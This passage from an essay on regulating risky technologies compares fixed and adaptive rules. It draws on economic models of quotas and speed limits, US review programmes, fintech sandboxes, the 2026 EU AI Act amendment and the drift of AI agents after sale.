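*U*(*p*, *x*) − *U*(*p*, 0) + *V*(*p*, *x*),

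and sets *F* = *U*(*p*, *K*) − *U*(*p*, 0), which is what the company would expect to gain if it learned nothing.

The fee does not depend on scale, so it does not distort the company's decision about when to stop. If private information makes the company want to stop early, society should want it to stop too, since society has more to lose. The quota protects against the opposite case, where the company is too willing to continue.

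Without a quota, the worst case is a company that keeps seeing no bad news and becomes just confident enough to continue. This could easily happen with rare disasters such as an engineered pandemic, because years without one look reassuring. Under some assumptions about attitudes to risk, society's expected loss then has no limit. Like a quota, a tax that rises steeply enough with scale can prevent this. Making companies pay for harm afterwards helps but is not enough, because the harm may appear only in the distant future and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

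The best quota rises or falls with the regulator's own beliefs, so it stays fixed if the regulator learns nothing, even if the company learns a great deal. A useful test for any proposal to make a rule adaptive is therefore whether the regulator will learn. The industry's growing confidence is not a sufficient reason to relax a limit, and an agency without the staff to judge the evidence would gain little from the power to revise the limit.

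### Speed limits

Some dangers appear only when a system is widely used, and others only after it has been used for a long time. Suppose a care robot sometimes drops people in unusual situations. This will be noticed sooner with a thousand robots in use than with ten. But if residents who no longer stand up by themselves slowly lose strength, that may not be noticeable in the first month, even with a thousand robots.

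*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. Information grows as the company scales up and as time passes, and later evidence can change the meaning of earlier results. For example, a fall that looked like an isolated accident may turn out to be an early sign of weakened muscles.

The regulator sets a cap *Kₜ* for each date *t*. The company may choose any scale *xₜ* up to the cap without paying anything, and may not exceed it:

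*xₜ* ≤ *Kₜ*, with *K*₁ ≤ *K*₂ ≤ … ≤ *K_T*.

Each cap depends on what the regulator has learned by then. To find the caps, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, which is the one that maximises the expected value of

*V*(*p*₁, *x*₁) + *βV*(*p*₂, *x*₂) + *β*²*V*(*p*₃, *x*₃) + …,

where *pₜ* is the current probability that the technology is good and *β* is a discount factor below 1. Although it is called a speed limit, it is formally a cap on total scale at each date, which restricts how far the company can expand in between.

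For care robots, the ministry might allow 100 in the first year and expect to allow 1,000 in the second. If the injury records were worrying, it would keep the cap at 100. In the theoretical model, the cap never falls because the company cannot reverse its expansion. This assumption fits a published AI model, which nobody can recall, better than a robot that the ministry can order out of a nursing home.

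#### Why private knowledge does not defeat the cap

The first theorem is that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns, for a broad class of differences between its interests and society's. The class covers cases where the company bears too little of the harm or receives too much of the benefit.

The proof first assumes that the company knows no more than the regulator. The regulator can then do no better than choose the technology's path itself, and the caps reproduce that path. A company that knows more may expand up to the cap, in which case society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If it stays below the cap, it gives up profit today to keep the option of avoiding harm later. Relative to its benefits, society bears at least as much of the harm as the company does, so it gains from that caution too. The regulator can therefore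 let a worried company slow down without asking why.

#### Why the regulator need not commit itself

Many policies work only if people believe that the regulator will keep a promise it may later want to break. A ministry might announce that it will never allow more than 100 robots, but it would want to raise the limit if the evidence was favourable. The company could expect this and plan for a higher limit.

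Under the second theorem, which is proved for a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and remains worth following after any sequence of events. At each date, the planned cap is the one the regulator would choose with its current information, so the regulator has no reason to change it.

Other policies can give the same guarantee at the start, such as one that charges the company for staying below the cap. But the regulator would later want to drop the charge, because without it a worried company would stop expanding sooner. The result also holds if slower expansion gives researchers time to develop safeguards that make a bad technology safe.

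### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem about commitment assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same. Lobbying or an election can change them, and the regulator may then prefer a different cap even if the evidence has not changed. This weakness matters most for technologies that are probably dangerous. If the technology in the earlier example were good with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, a perfect trial would be worth 15.8 and a permanent ban 0. If lobbyists overturned half of the bans on bad technologies, the trial policy would be worth −92.2. It would be better than a permanent ban only if they overturned fewer than about 7%.

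The regulator must also be able to measure scale and enforce the cap. Counting robots in nursing homes is fairly easy. A cap on training computation is less reliable, because as efficiency improves, companies can train more capable systems with the same amount of computation. If officials cannot detect a company that exceeds its cap, the guarantee no longer holds.

The model represents society's aims as *V*, but those aims are harder to know than a single symbol suggests. Two countries that value safety and independence differently could reasonably use the same method to set different caps, just as they could choose different braking assumptions for cars. Within one country, however, residents, families and nursing homes may disagree, and the model offers no way to decide whose interests count. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide who should set the limits.

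When there are several companies, capping each one separately does not limit the total. The ministry would have to divide an overall quota among them, and equal shares could hold back the company with the safest robot. Companies might also wait for a rival to make the first mistakes, or rush to use their share before bad news about a rival's product led the ministry to freeze the quota.

Rival countries create a similar problem when harm crosses borders. If a foreign company will release a dangerous model anyway, slowing a domestic release prevents only part of the harm. OpenAI's safety framework allows adjustments for this reason. But a country that waits can learn from accidents abroad. For harms that stay local, such as falls in nursing homes, foreign competition is a much weaker reason to hurry.

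Slow revision reduces the benefit of learning. If the trial in the original example reveals the truth after one year but the regulator needs three more years to act, the trial's value falls from 72.2 to 48.8. Permitting the technology at full scale during the same four years would give 56, because the technology is probably good. But if there is a 50% chance that nobody can withdraw a bad technology, the small trial is better, with a value of 47 compared with 38 for the full-scale launch. A rule should therefore specify what happens while a review is late.

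Late harms can make a short trial misleading. If the harm appears only in the third year, a one-year trial reveals nothing about it and is worth 18.2, while a three-year trial is worth 56.6. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for such delays, but only if the regulator knows they are possible. Too much caution also has drawbacks. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them.

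### The case for fixed rules

Companies need some predictability before they invest. Suppose a factory for care robots costs 30 units and earns 5 a year for ten years, but a review after three years could close it. The manufacturer expects to lose money if the chance of closure is above about 57%. At 20%, the factory is still worth building, with an expected profit of 13. Any chance of closure lowers expected profit, which is justified if an adaptive rule closes only factories making dangerous robots, but not if reviews are arbitrary and make no one safer.

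Regulators can reduce uncertainty about changes to an adaptive rule by announcing in advance when they will review it and what evidence they will consider. A fixed rule also leaves some uncertainty, because a legislature can amend it at any time, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. But a manufacturer under a fixed rule does not have to plan for the risk that a scheduled review will change it.

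Fixed rules also make equal treatment easier. Under a limit that changes each year, two companies with identical robots could get different decisions because one applied a few months later. A fixed limit treats both the same and gives officials less room to favour a company they know. It can still become unfair when conditions change, for instance if an old weight limit restricts a new robot that lifts heavy people more safely than nurses can.

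A fixed rule is also cheaper to enforce. An inspector can learn one limit and check it for years, and a small manufacturer can comply without following every consultation. Each revision of an adaptive rule requires data, analysis and retraining. If a review costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent, the ministry should leave the rule unchanged.

The choice between fixed and adaptive rules also affects democratic authority. Legislators vote on a fixed rule in public, and voters can hold them responsible for its content, whereas an adaptive rule often transfers later decisions to an agency. The legislature can keep more control by writing the rule's aim, the permitted range and the evidence required for a change into the law. For example, it could let the inspectorate move a lifting threshold between 30 and 60 kilograms but require a new vote for anything higher. A narrower range, however,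 leaves the inspectorate less able to respond to surprises.

A fixed rule also gives lobbyists fewer occasions to weaken it, and they may have to persuade a whole legislature instead of a few officials. But when an industry has written a weak rule into law, the same stability protects the industry, and a scheduled review may be the public's best chance to change the rule.

### Conditions that favour each

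| | Fixed rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the harm | People already understand it well, or the regulator is unlikely to learn more | The regulator expects useful evidence before the next review |
| Timing | Harm appears too late for any practical trial | Evidence arrives while officials can still act on it |
| Reversibility | Even a small trial could cause unacceptable harm, which favours a fixed ban | A small start limits the damage from a mistake |
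| Pace of change | The technology and its uses are stable | Capability changes faster than legislators can amend the law |
| Pressure on officials | Companies could influence most revisions | Independent officials decide on published evidence |
| Cost of change | Investments are large and hard to alter | Companies can adjust cheaply |

One law can contain both kinds of rule. The requirement for a working emergency stop can stay fixed, because the stop is valuable whatever the ministry later learns about care robots. The right limit on how many robots may work without live supervision depends on evidence that nobody has yet, so the ministry has good reason to start with a low limit and revise it, provided that its inspectors can collect and understand the records themselves.

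## How have rules designed to change worked in practice?

A ministry can promise to review its rule for care robots and never do it, or review it on time but with no new evidence. A comparison of real cases should therefore cover what triggers a revision, who decides on it, how long it takes and what the regulator learns. The longest records of such rules come from outside AI.

### Planned adaptation in the United States

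McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US federal programmes that keep old rules in line with new knowledge. They use the term "planned adaptation" only for programmes with a prior commitment to re-examine the rule from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review.

The idea has had support from both parties for decades. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their existing rules. Only Bush's 90-day review of 1992 left a public record of what the agencies did, and an economist who had advised both Reagan and Bush later found it hard to identify specific changes that resulted.

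McCray and colleagues collected 32 initiatives, mostly in environment, health and safety. They excluded more than half because they couldn't confirm that anyone had carried out the initiative or changed a rule in substance. The excluded initiatives included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In a few other cases, agencies changed rules without collecting new evidence, or collected evidence without changing rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

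Only five of the 32 qualified. They covered air quality, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

The air-quality programme is the most developed. Since 1980, Congress has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind each national air-quality standard every five years. EPA staff summarise the research and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. The EPA has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. It still completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others.

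The reviews also changed what the EPA measures. Early policy targeted visible black smoke, which officials measured as the total amount of suspended particles. When studies linked illness more strongly to smaller particles, the EPA switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. An agency that could change only the limit would have had to keep measuring total particles. AI laws could have the same problem if they let officials raise or lower a computing threshold but not replace it with a better measure of capability.

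Aviation safety is reviewed after accidents rather than on a schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and advises the authorities that write and apply the rules on what to change. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft and critics alleged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the board's advice. The board has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have implemented over 80% of them, though this figure doesn't measure how many lives the board's advice has saved.

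The programme for medicines was weaker because it depended on doctors reporting side effects. A busy doctor had to suspect the drug, doubt their own choice of treatment, and find time to file a report. A nursing home that had to report its own robot's failures would have similar reasons to stay quiet. Nutrition scientists used to update the recommended intakes about every five years, but after core funding ended in 1995 they could do so only when enough sponsors agreed to fund an update.

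All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that the pressure to adapt came from outside the agencies, usually from Congress. Agencies had understandable reasons to resist. Companies may question why they should obey a rule that might soon be relaxed, frequent changes can look like weakness, and reviews use money that could go to new rules. Regulated companies may also prefer a poor but stable rule, while public-interest groups may fear that companies will outspend them at every review.

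The survey is old, covers one country and relied partly on asking lawyers and officials for examples, so it probably missed some. It still suggests that legislatures wanting an adaptive rule should fund the gathering of evidence and let someone outside the agency enforce the timetable.

### What sandbox studies have measured

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator lets a firm test a product under agreed conditions. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one for financial technology in 2016, and more than 50 countries have since introduced their own.

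*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) estimated how the British sandbox affected firms' access to capital. Because firms entered in groups at different dates, the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that entered later, as they explain in VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*. This is fairer than a comparison with start-ups in general, because the FCA had accepted both sets of firms. The working paper of the same title (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) used five groups of entrants and funding data from early 2014 to mid-2019.

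After entering a regulatory sandbox, firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They also survived more often and patented more. Because firms entered at different times, a causal effect is plausible, though they may have applied when they were about to raise money anyway. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of benefits beyond the participating firms.

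The funding results don't measure safety or regulatory learning. An app that misleads borrowers about interest rates might earn more than an honest one and attract more investment as a result. A place in the sandbox can also reassure investors regardless of the trial's later results. Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* warns that sandboxes could leave consumers and investors unsure which products are reliable and which have merely had government help. A study of safety would compare customers' losses, and a study of regulatory learning would count the rules that the FCA changed because of a trial.

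### From a trial to a rule

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU has postponed it by a year.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* how a trial in one of these sandboxes could improve the law. In one example, a small company develops a hiring program. The Act sets general requirements for such programs, so the company and the supervising authority have to agree on what counts as fair enough and how to test it. At the end of the trial, they write an exit report together.

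National authorities and EU bodies would then look for patterns across many exit reports. Standards bodies could turn solutions that keep working into technical standards, and the European Commission could use the evidence to revise detailed rules or propose an amendment to the Act.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe the technical infrastructure for sandboxes as underdeveloped, and they leave open the design problem of how to combine results from many trials. For example, if one company tests a hiring program for bias by comparing how often it shortlists men and women, and another compares how often its program wrongly rejects them, an official can't simply add up the results. A shared, machine-readable format for requirements and tests would help, as would logs of how each trial reached its conclusions.

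Companies may also gain too much influence. They often know more about the technology than the authority does, and large companies can afford to send more people to standards committees. A solution that is cheap and easy to scale could then become the standard even if it protects people less well.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because a detailed standard written too early could fix a poor measure in place before trials reveal a better one. The history of particle limits supports this concern, but it also suggests an option with fewer drawbacks. The EPA enforced its early, imperfect measure while scientists looked for a better one. A provisional standard with a review date would similarly give a small company a rule to follow in the meantime. Which approach teaches regulators more is untested, since the paper is conceptual and reports no results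 from a working sandbox.

### The 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is mostly fixed, but the Commission can update certain parts, such as the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for general-purpose models. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block an update within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's power to make these updates lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under Article 112, the Commission must also consider every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need to change.

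These powers don't cover the dates when duties begin, so when the Commission wanted to postpone the high-risk duties, it needed a new law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original start of duties | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring programs | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

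The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have started.

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for checking products were not ready in time. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date could raise compliance costs more than was justified. It also said the changes would not reduce protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

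The Commission's original proposal was closer to an adaptive rule. The duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, or 12 months after for systems in products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). In the proposal, the dates that later became law were only the latest possible start dates.

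The Council and Parliament's committees preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, and the Commission doesn't control when the duties begin. But the duties can no longer start early if the standards arrive sooner than expected. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will have to apply the duties without them or amend the law again, as it would have under the Commission's version.

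#### Evidence or pressure

Nine civil society organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, opposed the amendment in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They objected that the EU had reopened the law before its main safeguards had taken effect. They also criticised the Commission for relying heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry and neglecting the advisory forum the Act provides for. In their view, the EU should have responded to the delays with better guidance and more resources for authorities. They fear companies will now treat the period before any new duty begins as a second chance to fight it.

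Niestadt's briefing supports some of the criticism of the process. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, and its consultations were brief. One call for evidence lasted four weeks and closed five weeks before the proposal appeared. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Without an impact assessment, it did not have to weigh that saving against the harm a delay might allow. The European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals, but that finding did not cover the AI amendment.

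The amendment did much more than move dates, and its parts rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Change | Official reason | Civil society objection |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties start later | Standards and national authorities were late | People go without the safeguards for longer |
| AI in machinery moves to the separate law on machinery | The two laws might overlap | Machinery law could miss problems such as bias and the monitoring of workers |
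| Providers publish less about systems they exempt from the high-risk tier | Simpler registration | Outsiders cannot see the reasons for an exemption or where the system is on sale |
| New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Such systems had come into widespread use | The harm is real, but legislators rushed the ban through the wrong procedure |

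The new bans, which made the law stricter, are the clearest response to evidence of harm. The delay responded to evidence about whether companies could comply. That is a legitimate reason to act, but late standards are not evidence that hiring programs have become less dangerous.

Lobbying is a more plausible explanation for the change on machinery. Several business organisations had asked to move AI rules for regulated sectors into sectoral laws, and EDRi describes intense lobbying by industry and the German government. However, EDRi was campaigning against the amendment, and overlap between two laws can be a real problem even when lobbyists raise it. If the law treats a care robot's lifting arm as machinery, the residents' protection now depends on the Commission adding comparable AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

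The delay also created an incentive to sell early. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company with nearly finished hiring software therefore has a reason to sell the first copy to a private employer in November 2027 rather than January 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of when they were first sold.

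Finally, regulators will have less evidence for their next decision. The postponed sandboxes were supposed to provide some of it, and Henning (2026) reports in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the public register of high-risk systems is also delayed. The EU could have kept both on their original timetable while it waited for the standards.

### Products that change after sale

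Even a review done on time can miss how a product changes between reviews. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for AI agents, which can behave differently after a few months without any software update because they have stored memories or responded to feedback.

EU law distinguishes changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment from a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. A substantial modification is an unforeseen change that affects whether the system complies with the law or alters its intended purpose. This distinction is fairly easy to apply to an update with a date and a version number, but much harder to apply to gradual drift.

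In an invented example, a hiring agent stores a record of which candidates managers chose. At release, it shortlists 30 of 100 test applications from men and 30 of 100 otherwise identical ones from women. Six months later, it shortlists 38 of the men's applications and 24 of the women's, although no engineer has changed it. The provider can detect the change only because it kept the test applications. To explain the change, the provider would also need a record of what the agent had stored and how that affected its decisions.

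Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace their drift. This is a legal argument, not a court ruling, and the AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents by early 2026. If they are right, more frequent reviews won't be enough, because a provider would first have to make the changes traceable, for instance by limiting what the agent can remember, logging its decisions and repeating the same tests. Nannini and colleagues want providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

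Drift is more worrying because the exemption for systems sold early ends only when their design changes significantly. An agent can drift while its design stays the same, so the hiring agent in the example might keep its exemption while treating women worse and worse. Lawmakers could close this gap by ending the exemption whenever an agent's results on a fixed set of tests move beyond an agreed margin.

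### Speed and legal force

Singapore's IMDA replaced the first version of its voluntary framework for AI agents after about four months, which shows how quickly a regulator can revise guidance. The table compares the framework with the binding rules and the British sandbox.

| Case | What triggers a revision | Who decides | Time taken | What the regulator or researchers learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
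| US air-quality standards | A five-year schedule, sometimes enforced by courts | The EPA, after an independent scientific review | Often more than five years | Smaller particles are more closely linked to illness |
| US aviation safety | An accident or a pattern of near misses | Transport authorities, on an independent board's advice | No fixed period | Causes of accidents that earlier checks had missed |
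| British financial sandbox | Nothing automatic; a trial need not change any rule | The FCA | Not measured in the funding studies | Firms in the sandbox raise more money |
| 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act | Late standards and authorities, and requests from industry | Parliament and the Council, on the Commission's proposal | Just over eight months | Companies and authorities were not ready |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Feedback from companies | IMDA | About four months | How companies apply the guidance |

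The EU took about twice as long as Singapore, even though its amendment changed legal duties across 27 countries. A legislature can evidently act within months when a deadline is close and the main institutions agree. But the EU saved some of that time by skipping an impact assessment, so its speed is a poor model for changes that could weaken safeguards.

IMDA could move quickly partly because its framework isn't binding. A company that dislikes the new version can ignore it, and a person harmed by an agent can't win a case just by showing that the company ignored the framework. Guidance is therefore a good way to test a requirement, such as a checkpoint before irreversible actions. If companies that use the checkpoint have fewer accidents, a legislature would have a reason to make it compulsory. A binding rule matters most for the companies least likely to adopt the checkpoint voluntarily.

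### Limits of the comparison

These cases differ in subject, purpose and legal system, so differences in their results can't be attributed to how the rules change. McCray and colleagues looked for programmes that combined review with learning, but did not compare air quality under reviewed and fixed limits. Pollutants are also easier to learn about than AI, because a particle of a given size stays much the same while scientists study it for ten years, whereas an agent may have a new model within months.

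None of these studies compares injuries or other outcomes under adaptive and fixed AI rules. The EU's duties for high-risk AI can't be compared this way yet because they haven't taken effect.

A health ministry could test a changing rule with a randomized trial. It could randomly assign nursing homes either a fixed limit on robots working without live supervision or a limit that inspectors revise each year, then compare injuries after the first revision. If homes averaged two robot injuries a year under the fixed limit and 1.5 under the revised one, the ministry would need about 110 homes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. That assumes injuries occur independently and homes are otherwise alike. Real homes vary more, so the trial would have to be larger or longer.
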